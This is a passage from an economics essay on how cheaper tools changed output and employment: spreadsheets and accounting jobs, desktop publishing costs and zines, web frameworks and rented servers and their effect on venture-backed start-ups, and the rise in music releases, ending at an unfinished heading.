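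The same figures are weak evidence that spreadsheets may have affected smaller deals. Buyouts of all kinds rose from 642 to 1,123 between the two periods, while their average value fell from $401 million to $132 million. Analysis is a larger share of the cost of a small deal, so cheaper analysis should help small deals most. But Kaplan and Strömberg warn that their database may miss many early transactions, particularly small ones, so some of the increase may come from better records.

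Credit seems to have limited how many large buyouts went through, though spreadsheets probably led bankers to consider more companies, and a wider range of them, than they would have on paper. A stronger test would compare banks that adopted spreadsheets early with banks that adopted them late, since both would have faced the same lenders.

### Fewer clerks and more accountants

*Planet Money* found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, the BBC reports. Goldstein thinks software replaced many of the people who did the sums, while clients began asking accountants to answer what-if questions. If he is right, the change in output also changed who was employed to produce it.

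Official figures support the fall in the number of clerks but raise doubts about its cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which begins in 2000, counts bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks.

| Year | Full-time clerks |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,112,000 |
| 2014 | 830,000 |
| 2019 | 657,000 |
| 2025 | 890,000 |

By 2014, the year before Goldstein's broadcast, the number had fallen by 282,000. If *Planet Money* counted similar workers around then, roughly 70% of its 400,000 lost jobs disappeared after 2000, when VisiCalc was already 20 years old. Later software, such as accounting packages that record transactions automatically, is a more likely cause of those losses, though spreadsheets may have played a part because companies can be slow to reorganise around a new tool. The recovery since 2019 also does not fit the idea that software steadily removes the work.

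The rise in accountants is harder to check, because a fair test would need a consistent count back to 1980. Total American employment grew by nearly half between 1980 and 2014, so the number of accountants would probably have risen a good deal without spreadsheets. More recently, the number has fallen. Fortune (2022) reported that 17% fewer accountants and auditors were employed in 2021 than at the 2019 peak. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* gives a loss of 340,000 over five years, which left 1.6 million, and suggests that time-saving software may have contributed. That loss is more than half the gain *Planet Money* reported.

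Another possible reason for the decline is that people who would once have become accountants went into finance. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22% of American undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. Much of the scenario modelling that spreadsheets made easier is done in finance, so counting only accountants may understate the growth in analytical work. Students may also have chosen finance for the pay.

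### Errors and the cost of checking

When the work was done on paper, one of Jackson's employees checked every figure. A spreadsheet doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but it applies a wrong formula to every scenario, and the screen normally shows only the results. Levy cites an August 1984 *Wall Street Journal* report that a Texas oil and gas company fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model caused it to lose millions of dollars in an acquisition.

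Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) brings together 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets working alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained errors, close to the rates that software companies find in lines of code. Even a small rate matters because results depend on chains of cells. If each cell has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among n cells is 1 − (1 − e)^n. At 3.9%, the chance is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100.

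Panko also collected 85 close inspections, most by commercial auditing firms, of spreadsheets that organisations were using, and 94% of the spreadsheets had errors. Auditors' clients may have sent in their most complicated or worrying files, so the figure for ordinary spreadsheets could be lower.

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) examined how much errors mattered, which is a more useful question for a manager. Two researchers audited each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, then discussed the problems with its developer. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117, of which 47 made no difference to any result. Most of the rest changed a figure by less than 10%, but the largest changed one by over $100 million. The developers were volunteers who had chosen files they understood well, so this sample is probably biased in the opposite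 direction from Panko's.

Spreadsheets were not checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One of the best assigned shifts to nurses and doctors, where a mistake would soon have been obvious. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions. The developers' most common excuse was lack of time.

Checking spreadsheets properly would use up much of the time they save. Panko reports that people working alone found about 60% of the errors in spreadsheets, and he recommends the team inspections that software companies use. The field inspections took several days per spreadsheet. Jackson's jobs were smaller, but a single eight-hour day of checking would turn his 15 minutes into 8.25 hours and cut the speedup from 80-fold to 2.4-fold. Most people skip this checking, which accounts for part of the time they save.

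A few employers did have spreadsheets checked by hand. Jeffrey Diehl told Gizmodo that at J.P. Morgan in the 1980s he compared leasing offices with buying them over 75 years, and his boss made him work through all 300 cash flows on a calculator as well. This showed them that VisiCalc numbered the first period 1 and Lotus numbered it 0, so VisiCalc discounted the first payment and Lotus did not. With quarterly payments and interest at 10% a year, a mistake of one period changes the total value by about 2.4%, which is too little to look wrong on the screen.

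## Desktop publishing: cheap pages, costly distribution

By 1984 an analyst with a spreadsheet could produce a 50-page report full of charts, but it still looked typed unless someone paid a typesetter. Desktop publishing, which arrived the next year, let anyone with a personal computer and a laser printer make pages that looked nearly typeset. It did much less to reduce the cost of printing and mailing the copies. Many prices survive from the time, but the evidence on what people published is much thinner and consists mostly of journalists' examples, a survey of firms and one collector's estimate.

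### Setting a page before 1985

Reisenberger (1988), in *Publish and be damned!*, describes the old process from the customer's side. He ran a translation company in Canterbury that had recently taken up desktop publishing. An editor marked the text with type sizes and sent it to a typesetter, who returned it as galleys, long strips of type without page breaks. The author corrected the galleys and sent them back. Someone else prepared the illustrations and sent them to a camera operator. Then text and pictures had to be cut up and pasted onto layout sheets, and any late change meant another trip to the typesetter. The finished sheets, or masters, went to a printer, who made plates from them and printed the copies.

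Typesetting was a skilled, unionised trade. The International Typographical Union set the standards for the work through most of the twentieth century, according to the introduction to *As the Ink Fades* (2017), an interview with the former typesetter Michael Neuschatz. The consultancy Butler Cox noted in *Desktop Publishing* (1987) that companies typed or word-processed most of their documents and reserved typesetting for things like brochures and manuals.

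### What PageMaker and the LaserWriter replaced

Four products came together in 1985. Apple's Macintosh computer showed a page on the screen roughly as it would print. Aldus's PageMaker program let the user arrange columns of text and pictures on that page with a mouse. Adobe's PostScript language described the finished page to the printer. Apple's $7,000 laser printer, the LaserWriter, printed the page at 300 dots per inch. *The Desktop-Publishing Phenomenon* (Seybold, 1987) dates the start of desktop publishing to the LaserWriter's debut.

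PostScript is the least familiar of the four, but much of the rest depended on it. Reisenberger explains that most laser printers stored a separate pattern of dots for every size of every typeface, so their memory held only a few fairly small sizes. A PostScript printer stored one mathematical outline of each typeface and scaled it to any size. The same file could also be printed on a professional machine such as the Linotronic 300, which cost $57,900 and printed up to 2,540 dots per inch. Publishers could therefore check their pages on a cheap printer and pay a typesetter only for the final version. The buyer's guide *Desktop Publishing* (1986) estimated that the savings on proofs alone could eventually pay for a system.

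In Reisenberger's comparison, desktop publishing eliminates the galleys, the rounds of correction and the pasting, but not editing, final proofreading or the trip to the printer. Butler Cox cites a Hewlett-Packard survey in which the eliminated steps took 65% of production time, so removing them would make the work at most 2.9 times as fast. Hewlett-Packard sold laser printers, so it had an incentive to report a large figure.

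### The cost of a page

The most detailed accounts come from Science Research Associates, an IBM subsidiary in Chicago. Butler Cox reports that the company spent $1.16 million on 23,000 master pages in 1983, or $50 each. By 1985 it had brought much of the typesetting in-house and spent $760,000 on 24,000 pages, or $32 each. The company used a mainframe, so these figures show the saving from bringing typesetting in-house, not the effect of PageMaker.

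Other estimates differ widely. David Thornburg, an editor at the computer magazine *Compute!*, wrote that typesetting, proofreading and editing a 100-page manual could cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars a page. BusinessWeek's *Now the Print Shop Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (1986) quotes an analyst who put the cost of preparing technical documents at $300 a page by hand and less than half that electronically. The $300 figure probably covers more of the work, such as technical drawing.

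The cost per page of desktop publishing depends on how many pages share the equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top* gives the price of a computer, printer and program in September 1986. Butler Cox adds $1,000 to $2,000 a year for training, breakdowns and similar costs. The table uses a three-year life for the equipment, running costs of $1,500 a year, and an hour of labor per page at $15.

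| Pages a year | Equipment and running costs per page | Total per page |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $48 | $63 |
| 250 | $19 | $34 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $20 |

If a typesetter charges $50 a page, the equipment pays for itself at about 140 pages a year. Software International, which published software manuals, had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages a year to be typeset. It told the Monitor that it switched in January and had recovered its costs by August.

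A club with a 24-page quarterly newsletter produces only 96 pages a year, so it would have lost money by buying its own system. It could borrow an office machine or pay a shop for LaserWriter printouts. *Notes on the Printed Letter*, an article from the time, describes shops in Berkeley undercutting one another for that business. Compute! (1987) reported that a typical laser printer cost about $3,000 by October 1987, which would lower the break-even point to about 100 pages a year.

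### Short runs

Layout costs the same whether a publisher prints 500 copies or 500,000, so cheaper layout should help small publications most. Suppose laying out a 24-page issue costs $1,200 at $50 a page, or $480 at $20 a page, and each copy costs $1 to print and post. The last column uses the same elasticity of demand, 1.5, as the earlier examples.

| Copies | Layout's share of the old cost | Fall in total cost | Growth in the number of such titles |
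|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71% | 42% | 2.3-fold |
| 5,000 | 19% | 12% | 1.2-fold |
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | almost none |

The figure of one dollar a copy is a guess, and large runs cost less per copy. Even at 50 cents a copy, layout would be only half a percent of the cost of the largest run. These figures exclude the cost of writing, which volunteers often do for small publications.

Desktop publishing may have made new kinds of publication viable. The Monitor found examples in Juris, a tabloid for lawyers in Oakland; Daddy's Junkey Mail, for buyers of used musical instruments; and Balloon Life, for hot-air-balloon enthusiasts. The newspaper thought typesetting costs would have made such magazines impossible a few years earlier. A university writing guide, WAC Clearinghouse's *Desktop Publishing*, makes the same claim about an English department's 24-page newsletter in 1997.

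These look like marginal projects, but a reporter looking for novelties will find some. Without desktop publishing, a balloonists' newsletter could still have been typed. *LaserWriter Revolution* (Danish, 1985) had predicted a boom in community, weekly and trade papers, but we can't tell from three titles whether it happened.

### The same documents in better type

Butler Cox surveyed more than 200 organisations in Europe in 1987, and the results suggest that desktop publishing did little to change what organisations produced. Respondents rated reference manuals as their most important use of it, followed by reports and letters to customers and suppliers, internal reports and sales proposals. Companies had produced all of these before desktop publishing. Respondents gave much the same ranking for their likely uses in three years' time.

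They named better appearance more often than any other single benefit, although the various cost savings together were named more often. Sampson/Tyrrell, a London design consultancy, used the system for almost everything it sent out, including estimates and letters. At Science Research Associates, the cost of a page fell by 37% in two years while the number of pages rose by only 4%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1. A company that needs one manual for each product still needs only one when manuals become cheaper.

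Presentation slides may be an exception within firms. Butler Cox put the traditional cost at $30 to $50 a slide. A $5,000 attachment for a personal computer could make them for about a dollar each, so it paid for itself within 175 slides. But few respondents rated slides as their main use in 1987.

Some of the extra work never reached a reader, so a count of publications would miss it. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* reports that designers competing for a job used the time they saved to mock up more alternatives for the client. Like the restaurant owner with his 15 spreadsheet scenarios, they produced more versions before choosing one.

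The survey and the newspaper examples don't really conflict, because they cover different groups. Butler Cox surveyed established organisations that already produced manuals and reports, while Balloon Life was a new publication. If desktop publishing did greatly change what was published, that change should have come from small publishers, which nobody surveyed.

### Fanzines and the photocopier

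Fanzines, or zines, are homemade magazines that people publish for love rather than profit. *Regression Toward the Zine (10)* (Glenn, 2013) reprints a 1990 description of the field by Mike Gunderloy, who reviewed zines in his own magazine, Factsheet Five. Gunderloy had collected about 10,000 titles and thought he was seeing at best a tenth of the zines Americans published. Their subjects included Japanese monster films, renga poetry and the preservation of cave fish. Only a few hundred had ever passed a circulation of 1,000.

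His figure of one-tenth is a guess, and he gives none for earlier years. He also estimated that half of all zines closed within two years. At that rate nearly 30% close every year, so the number in print can hold steady while the titles and subjects change quickly.

Zines are the best evidence of new kinds of small publication in these years, but PageMaker probably had little to do with most of them. The journalism institute Poynter (2002) found that many zine makers wrote by hand or on old typewriters and then photocopied the pages. School Library Journal's *A Brief History of Zines* credits the growth of self-publishing in the 1980s and 1990s to photocopiers and copy shops. Time's *Zine But Not Heard* says that many editors used desktop computers, but they still relied on the copier and the post. Gunderloy credited cheap photocopiers, cheap computers and cheap postage. Handwritten pages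 had always cost almost nothing to lay out, and the copier made them cheap to reproduce in small runs.

### Ugly pages

People complained at the time that amateurs were producing ugly documents. Butler Cox warned that letting untrained staff "indulge themselves" could lower quality, and compared them to amateur carpenters, most of whom cut straighter with a handsaw than with an electric saw. It also thought that, with sensible guidelines, an average user could make a far better document with desktop publishing than with a typewriter or word processor.

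The average document can improve even as the average typeset-looking document gets worse. Suppose an organisation produces 100 typeset documents that a designer would score 9 out of 10 and 900 typed ones that score 3. Staff then lay out 300 of the typed ones on a Macintosh, which raises their score to 5. The average for all documents rises from 3.6 to 4.2, but the average for documents that look typeset, which people compare with professional work, falls from 9 to 6. Complaints about badly designed pages are therefore reasonable evidence that amateurs had begun laying out pages, but poor evidence that the average document got worse. Quality may well have fallen where a firm took a brochure away from its typesetter and gave it to a secretary.

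### Typesetters and designers

In 1996 about 20,000 Americans worked as typesetters, 15,000 in paste-up and 30,000 as desktop publishing specialists. Government forecasters expected 53,000 specialists by 2006. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counts 34,280. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were only 32,000 in 2006, partly because workers in other jobs were learning to do the layout themselves, and its current figures show 4,600 in 2025. Most of the work is now done by people with other job titles, so these figures are good evidence of who makes pages but very weak evidence of how many pages are made.

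WhatTheyThink's *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, by the trade economist Joe Webb, compares employment in 1987 with employment about twenty years later. Specialist prepress shops, which did typesetting and platemaking for printers, went from 70,000 employees to 25,000, while the number of graphic designers, including freelancers, rose from about 56,000 to 163,000. Webb attributes much of this shift to desktop publishing. But the growth of the web also created demand for designers in those years, and official statistics had no separate category for graphic design in 1987, so his 1987 figure for designers is uncertain.

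### Printing, postage and shelf space

Seybold objected to the word "publishing" because to him it implied getting copies to readers. The LaserWriter was not built for that. Printing on both sides of a sheet was awkward. *Desktop Publishing* gives 3,500 pages a month as the normal volume for an inexpensive laser printer, enough for about 145 copies of a 24-page newsletter. For longer runs, publishers still took their masters to a printing firm, as Software International did with its manuals.

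Desktop publishing saved mass-market publishers very little per copy. If desktop layout saves $30 a page, a 300-page book costs $9,000 less to prepare. That is $18 a copy for a local history with a run of 500, but 18 cents a copy for a paperback with a run of 50,000. The paperback's publisher still paid for paper, presses and lorries, and shops still had to remove one book to make room for another. Cheaper pages gave the publisher almost no reason to choose different books, at least until online selling and self-publishing through Amazon made it possible to sell books without shop shelf space.

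Publishers changed how they made pages. Reisenberger estimated in 1987 that more than half of American typesetters were already preparing work on Macintoshes. The claim that the kinds of books changed little is inferred from costs. Counting titles by subject before and after 1985 would test it.

Newsletters should be easier to count. Libraries hold Oxbridge Communications' *Oxbridge directory of newsletters* (1979), which ran until 2015, and its 1971 predecessor, so a researcher could compare subjects before and after PageMaker. The commonly cited totals come from much later. destinationCRM's *Twice as Many Online Newsletters Expected in 2004* reports 12,796 newsletters in the 2003 edition and 13,197 in the next. Directories also grow when their compilers search harder, and Holland's *5,000 Email Newsletters?* (2004) raised that doubt about the same editions. The directories probably never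 listed church and club bulletins.

Adweek's *Newsletter News* gives the directory's figures for five years when distribution had become cheap and many publishers were moving to email.

| Format | At the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Print only | 7,395 | 4,180 |
| Print and electronic | 4,949 | 4,859 |
| Electronic only | 1,053 | 6,055 |
| Total | 13,397 | 15,094 |

The total rose by 13%, while the share with no print edition went from 8% to 40%. Adweek lists subjects only for the final year, when the top ones were law, computing and investment, so we cannot tell from these figures whether email brought in new subjects or just carried the old ones more cheaply.

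## Web frameworks and rented servers: which companies got started

Email let newsletter publishers reach one more reader for almost nothing, but a company that wanted to take orders or store customers' files online still needed a program to build its pages and a computer to run it day and night. Between 2004 and 2006, web frameworks cut the time it took to write the program, and rented servers cut the money a company had to spend before it knew whether it had customers. The evidence on frameworks is mostly testimony and adoption figures, but for rented servers there is a difference-in-differences study of nearly 9,000 American start-ups.

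### What a framework supplies

When a shopper clicks on a lamp in an online shop, her browser sends the shop's computer an address ending in, say, /products/42. A program then has to choose which code to run, fetch record 42 from a database, put the lamp's name and price into a page layout and send the page back. If she buys the lamp, the program also has to check her form, keep track of who she is and store the order. Almost every site needs these steps, and programmers used to write the code for them from scratch or copy it from an earlier project. A web framework provides that code ready-made, and programmers add the parts specific to their site.

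Ruby on Rails, a framework for the Ruby programming language, came out in July 2004. With one command, a Rails programmer can create working pages for adding, viewing, changing and deleting a site's products. Django, which followed a year later for the Python language, automatically builds the pages staff use to edit the site's content. WordPress requires even less programming. It is a content management system, which HTTP Archive's *CMS* defines as software for creating and updating web content without editing code for every change. A WordPress user picks a design, types in the text and adds plug-ins for features such as a shop.

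The best-known estimate of the speedup comes from Paul Graham, an investor who had founded a web company in 1995. Graham (2005) wrote that one or two programmers using Python or Ruby could now do work that had once taken a typical start-up ten programmers using C++. His example was Basecamp, a project-management program that David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Rails, wrote alone. That implies a five- to tenfold speedup, similar to the Fortran team's claims. But Graham was estimating from experience, and he credited the languages, not the frameworks.

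A contest gives a more controlled comparison. In Plat_Forms' *The Results 2011* (2011), Ruby teams completed more of a common specification than the average team, and so did Java teams, by a smaller margin. Ruby's lead was therefore larger over some languages than others. With only a few teams per language, the contest can't separate the effect of a framework from the skill of the people who chose it.

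### More sites, with more similar pages

WordPress ran 13% of all websites in 2011 and 43% in 2025, according to HostAdvice's *WordPress Statistics for 2026*. Like Fortran's adoption figures, these shares include existing work moved to the new tool, such as a bakery's old site.

In August 2026, W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026) listed WordPress on 41.1% of all websites and WooCommerce, a plug-in that adds a shop, on 19.8% of those, so about 8% of all websites are WordPress shops. To know how many of them a cheap plug-in made possible, we would need a count of small online shops from before such plug-ins existed.

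The people building websites probably changed more clearly than what they built. HTTP Archive reports that about 60% of WordPress sites use page builders, which let people arrange a page without writing code. Wix and Shopify also need no programming. Wix runs about 5% of the sites that have a content management system and Shopify runs 7 to 8%, but they run almost none of the 10,000 most popular. People who couldn't program seem to have added mostly small sites.

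Ready-made parts may also have made sites look more alike. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, Goree, Crandall and colleagues compared archived home pages of 100 large companies from 2003 to 2019. A program divided each page into nested boxes and measured how much it would have to add, remove or change them to turn one layout into another. The average difference between two layouts fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019. Sites that shared Bootstrap, a free library of page parts, had especially similar layouts. The sites' own code became less alike over the same years, so direct copying probably doesn't explain the change.

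Phones could also explain the narrower range of layouts, since a page that has to fit a narrow screen has fewer possible arrangements. Among the 11 experienced designers whom Goree and colleagues interviewed, some said that templates let people without design training produce good sites. One blamed the similarity on software engineers who moved into web design around 2012 to 2014 and kept the frameworks' default settings. If they are right, the tools let a wider range of people make sites but reduced the variety of layouts. All 100 companies had websites throughout, so their home pages can't show whether new kinds of site appeared.

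### Renting a computer by the hour

Amazon began renting out storage in the spring of 2006 and computers that August, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the AWS launch announcement, listed a machine with a 1.7 GHz processor at 10 cents an hour. Running one all year cost $876. A researcher analysing brain scans, who needed up to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks, could rent them for about $4 a session.

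Before that, according to the announcement, a company had to buy or rent enough servers for its present needs and pay in advance for growth and sudden bursts of visitors. Machines stood idle if it overestimated demand, and if it underestimated, visitors got an error message just as the site became popular.

Suppose a photo-sharing site needs one server if few people come and 20 if it catches on, and the chance of catching on is one in ten. At $3,000 a server, the price Graham paid in 1995, a founder who wants to be ready has to buy all 20 in advance for $60,000. Renting at Amazon's price, she spends $876 in the first year if the site fails to catch on and at most $17,520 if it does, for an expected cost of about $2,500. But if the site stays popular, her rent will add up to more than $60,000 within three and a half years, though owning the servers would also mean paying for electricity and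 repairs.

Renting did not make computing cheaper for a successful company. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives the example of the file-storage company Dropbox, which began on Amazon's machines in 2007 and moved to its own in 2015, once it was large enough to save money that way. Unlike frameworks, which reduced the cost of a step, rented servers mostly let a company postpone a cost until it knew more.

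Many accounts of the period overstate how much renting servers saved. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why Software Is Eating the World* (a16z, 2011) that running a basic internet application cost about $150,000 a month in 2000 and about $1,500 a month on Amazon's servers in 2011. A hundredfold fall in 11 years means the cost halved about every 20 months, close to the rate at which computing was getting cheaper anyway.

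Start-up costs had also fallen a lot before Amazon rented out its first computer. Joe Kraus founded the search company Excite in the 1990s and JotSpot a decade later. In InternetNews' *Joe Kraus, CEO, JotSpot*, he said that it took $3 million to get Excite from concept to market and $100,000 for JotSpot. Graham's 1995 company spent $5,000 on web-server software, $3,000 on a computer and about $30,000 on publicity, and by 2005 he thought a founder could get all three for nothing. A small launch was already cheap by then, and Amazon removed the cost of being ready for a large number of users.

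### How a cheaper first test favours long shots

Most new companies fail completely and a few succeed enormously. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016) explain in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that nobody can tell which is which without a sequence of investments. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies with other people's money, therefore invest in stages. Ewens and colleagues use a two-stage model. The investor first pays X for a test, such as a prototype or a launch to the first customers. The test goes well with probability p₁. If it does, the investor pays Y to expand the company, which succeeds with probability p_S and is then worth V. If the test goes badly, the investor stops and loses only X.

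After a good test the company is worth p_S × V − Y. The first round is worth paying for if p₁ × (p_S × V − Y) is greater than X, so the investor will accept any venture whose chance of a good test is at least

p₁ = X / (p_S × V − Y)

Ewens and colleagues give the example of a company that, after a good test, has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. Its expected value is then $40 million, or $30 million after subtracting the $10 million cost of expansion. The table assumes a one-in-ten chance of a good test. The last column, which is not from their example, keeps total spending at the old level but moves $2 million from the first round to the second, as rented servers did.

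| | Expensive test | Cheap test | Cost postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $4m | $2m | $2m |
| Second round | $10m | $10m | $12m |
| Value after a good test | $30m | $30m | $28m |
| Lowest acceptable chance of a good test | 13.3% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Expected profit at a 10% chance | −$1m | +$1m | +$0.8m |

Investors fund the venture only when the test is cheap. Postponing part of the cost is nearly as good for them as removing it, because nine times out of ten they never pay that part.

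This works because the investor can stop after a bad test. Suppose a company that does badly in the test would still have a 5% chance of success. An investor who had to commit the full $12 million at the start would have an 8.5% chance of receiving $100 million, for an expected loss of $3.5 million. With the right to stop, the same venture has an expected profit of $1 million. A cheaper test in effect lowers the price of that right.

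Cheap tests also let in companies that are simply worse. A venture might have a 20% chance of a good test but be worth only $12 million after it. Its first round is worth $2.4 million, so investors would again reject it if the round cost $4 million and fund it if the round cost $2 million. In the model, this venture differs from a long shot in how much its price rises after a good test. If investors compete until they expect no profit, a company's price after the first round is its chance of a good test (p₁) times its value after one. A good test therefore raises the long shot's price tenfold, from $3 million to $30 million. It raises the worse company's price fivefold, from $2.4 million to $12 million, as it would for any company with a 20% chance. If cheap tests let in mainly long shots, more companies should fail after the first round, and the survivors' valuations should rise more.

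### Start-ups before and after 2006

To test this, Ewens and colleagues studied the first early-stage investments that 8,961 American companies received from 2002 to 2010. They used how often company descriptions included words such as "online" and "hosting" to separate eight sectors that stood to gain from rented servers, including software, retailers, and travel and leisure, from nineteen that did not, such as semiconductors and biopharmaceuticals. They then compared how the two groups changed after 2005, often comparing an investor's deals only with the same investor's other deals.

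First rounds in the web sectors became about 20% smaller relative to those in other sectors (estimates range from 15 to 27%), a difference of $670,000 to $1.3 million. A year after the first round, web companies had raised about 20% less than they would have without the change, and after two years 10% less. Among those that survived three years there was no difference, as we would expect if renting postponed the cost of servers.

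Investors made first investments in about 720 companies a year in the web sectors, up from about 385, without a matching rise in follow-on funding. People in the business call this "spray and pray". Established investors, those with at least three deals before 2006, became less likely to take a seat on a company's board in the first round. Across all investors, the average age of a founding team, which was about 40, fell by about two years. The chance that a team included someone who had founded a company before fell by about four percentage points, against an average of 26%.

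The evidence on failure is more mixed. Companies backed by the established investors became five percentage points less likely to get another round or a successful sale, and five points more likely to fail. Across all investors, the drop was only two points and the rise only one, so both could be due to chance.

Valuations are the better sign of long shots. Among companies that raised a second round, the rise in value between rounds was nearly 20% larger in the web sectors after 2005, and larger still for teams of first-time founders. If cheaper servers had mainly let in worse companies, the rise should have stayed about the same. But the database has both valuations for only 1,066 companies. Excitement about social networks could also have raised the second-round prices of web companies without changing their chances of success, though it would not explain why more of them failed.

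Investors are also poor at predicting which long shots will succeed. Ewens and colleagues cite Fred Wilson, whose firm turned down Airbnb in 2009 because its partners couldn't see air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel rooms. Since nobody can rank such companies in advance, some of the extra ones are likely to be hits.

### Which sectors grew

Ewens and colleagues conclude that cheap tests reduced the share of complex technologies, for which early experiments are more expensive and less informative. The counts behind their study are yearly averages of the number of companies receiving their first investment.

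| Sector | 2002–05 | 2006–10 | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight web sectors | 385 | 721 | 52% | 60% |
| Consumer information services | 34 | 185 | 5% | 15% |
| Business support services | 69 | 184 | 9% | 15% |
| Software | 210 | 220 | 29% | 18% |
| All nineteen other sectors | 352 | 472 | 48% | 40% |
| Biopharmaceuticals | 87 | 113 | 12% | 9% |
| Semiconductors | 44 | 19 | 6% | 2% |
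| Renewable energy | 9 | 43 | 1% | 4% |

If the web sectors had grown by 34%, like the others, they would have had about 517 new companies a year and kept their 52% share. They had about 200 more than that, and the difference is the estimated effect of cheaper starts on the mix of new companies.

Consumer information services, which includes social networks and search sites, grew more than fivefold. More than half of its companies already had one of the web-related words in their descriptions before 2006, compared with 7% in software, which hardly grew. That fits the cheap-test argument, but the sector labels are uncertain. A company selling accounting programs on disc might count as software, while one doing customers' accounts through a website might count as business support. Some of the shift within the web sectors may therefore be a change of label, so the total for all eight sectors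 is safer evidence.

Complex technologies often received a smaller share of new investments even as the number of companies grew. Biopharmaceuticals fell from 12% to 9% of new investments, while the number of companies rose by about 30%. Ewens and colleagues also looked at the money that venture funds raised and found no sign that web companies had crowded out the rest. A falling share therefore doesn't show that investors stopped backing difficult science. Biotechnology might still have grown faster if web companies had not taken up so much of investors' time.

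The exceptions are large. The number of semiconductor start-ups fell by more than half, while the number in renewable energy grew almost fivefold, even though Ewens and colleagues use renewable energy as an example of a field where learning is slow and expensive. Energy prices and public subsidies probably mattered more in that field than the cost of a first test.

### Was it Amazon or Rails?

Rails and Django arrived just before Amazon's servers and helped many of the same companies, so a simple comparison of sectors could be measuring the combined effect of all three. Ewens and colleagues considered this problem, noting that Google searches for Ruby on Rails rose quickly in the two years before Amazon's launch while searches for open-source software in general stayed flat. When they moved the assumed date of the change a year earlier or later, the effects were no longer significant. Excluding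 companies connected with mobile apps, or the crisis year of 2009, changed the results little.

These checks work better against a rival explanation that arrived suddenly than one that spread gradually. Programmers look up a new framework before companies build products with it, so Rails could have been spreading through start-ups for the whole period after 2006. Amazon's service spread gradually too. According to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026), it began with one type of server in one region. At first, it was open to customers only as a limited test. It eventually became standard. The investor Albert Wenger wrote on his weblog, Continuations, that nearly every start-up he saw was beginning on Amazon's or Rackspace's cloud.

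The best reason to credit rented servers rather than cheaper coding is that total funding caught up after three years. Cheaper coding should have lowered a company's costs permanently, while rented servers would only delay them. But companies that saved on programmers may have spent the money on advertising, which would produce the same pattern. Ewens and colleagues accept that open-source tools may have contributed, and note that these would also work by making the first test cheaper. For the question of what got built, which tool was responsible matters less than the faster growth of sectors where starting a company became cheaper.

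### Companies without investors

Venture capital pays for only some of what people build. In *Entrepreneurs, angels, and the cost of launch* (June 2005), David Heinemeier Hansson responded to Kraus's figures by noting that his own company had launched without outside investors and lived on its revenue. He thought the more interesting change was how much people could do with little or no investment. Graham, in *Could VC be a Casualty of the Recession?*, argued that the biggest expense for many start-ups was now the founders' living costs, so start-ups depended less on venture capitalists than they had ten years earlier.

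If they are right, the venture data understate the growth in the number of companies and may distort the mix. If cheaper tools let steady, modestly profitable companies fund themselves, those companies would not appear in investors' records. Long shots would then make up a larger share of the companies that did appear, even if the mix of all new companies had not changed. This could partly explain Ewens and colleagues' valuation results, because their database covers only companies that took investors' money.

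It is clearer that new people started companies than that they built new kinds of product. In *Web Startups Are A Commodity* (AVC, 2007), Wilson quoted Graham as saying that founders used to need investors' permission and now needed only courage. Several people in the latest group Graham had funded had thought of applying before but had taken jobs instead. His firm, Y Combinator, had opened in 2005 as the first accelerator, a programme that gives groups of new founders a little money and several months of advice. Ewens and colleagues see accelerators as a response to investors no longer having time to advise the companies they backed, and cite estimates of the number of accelerators that range from 300 to more than 2,000.

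Graham said Y Combinator competed more with employers than with venture capitalists. In 2008 he said it had not funded any biotechnology companies because they were still expensive to start. Gene-editing methods have since made some biotechnology companies cheaper to start, which is one reason Ewens and colleagues ended their comparison in 2010.

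## Recorded music and books

Venture capitalists backed more long shots once a first test became cheap, because they could not tell in advance which would succeed. Record labels and publishers have the same trouble with songs and books. The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, as recording and distribution became cheap. The number of new e-books has tripled since 2022, as people began writing them with language models (AI systems that produce text). The economist Joel Waldfogel and co-authors have studied both increases with similar methods. The new music included many hits, but the gains in books have so far come mostly among less popular titles.

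### Making records without a label

Before digital music, a musician without a record contract could play concerts but had almost no chance of finding a large audience. Labels paid for recording and distribution, and sent radio stations more songs than they had time to play. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) describes how this changed. GarageBand, a program for Apple computers, does the work of a recording studio, and iTunes and later streaming services delivered songs directly to listeners. Promotion also became more efficient. A radio station trying out a new song takes up the time of thousands of people, while an online service such as Pandora can try it on a few who like similar music.

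Musicians released more songs even though there was less money in them. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2018, report that worldwide revenue from recorded music had fallen by 70% since 1999. For output to triple in a shrinking market, the cost of releasing a song must have fallen a long way. They estimated this cost from the expected first-year revenue of the least promising song released, assuming that nobody would release a song expecting to lose money. Under that assumption, the cost had to fall from about $1,800 a song to about $19. If some musicians knowingly release songs at a loss for pleasure, the true cost would be higher.

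### The random long tail

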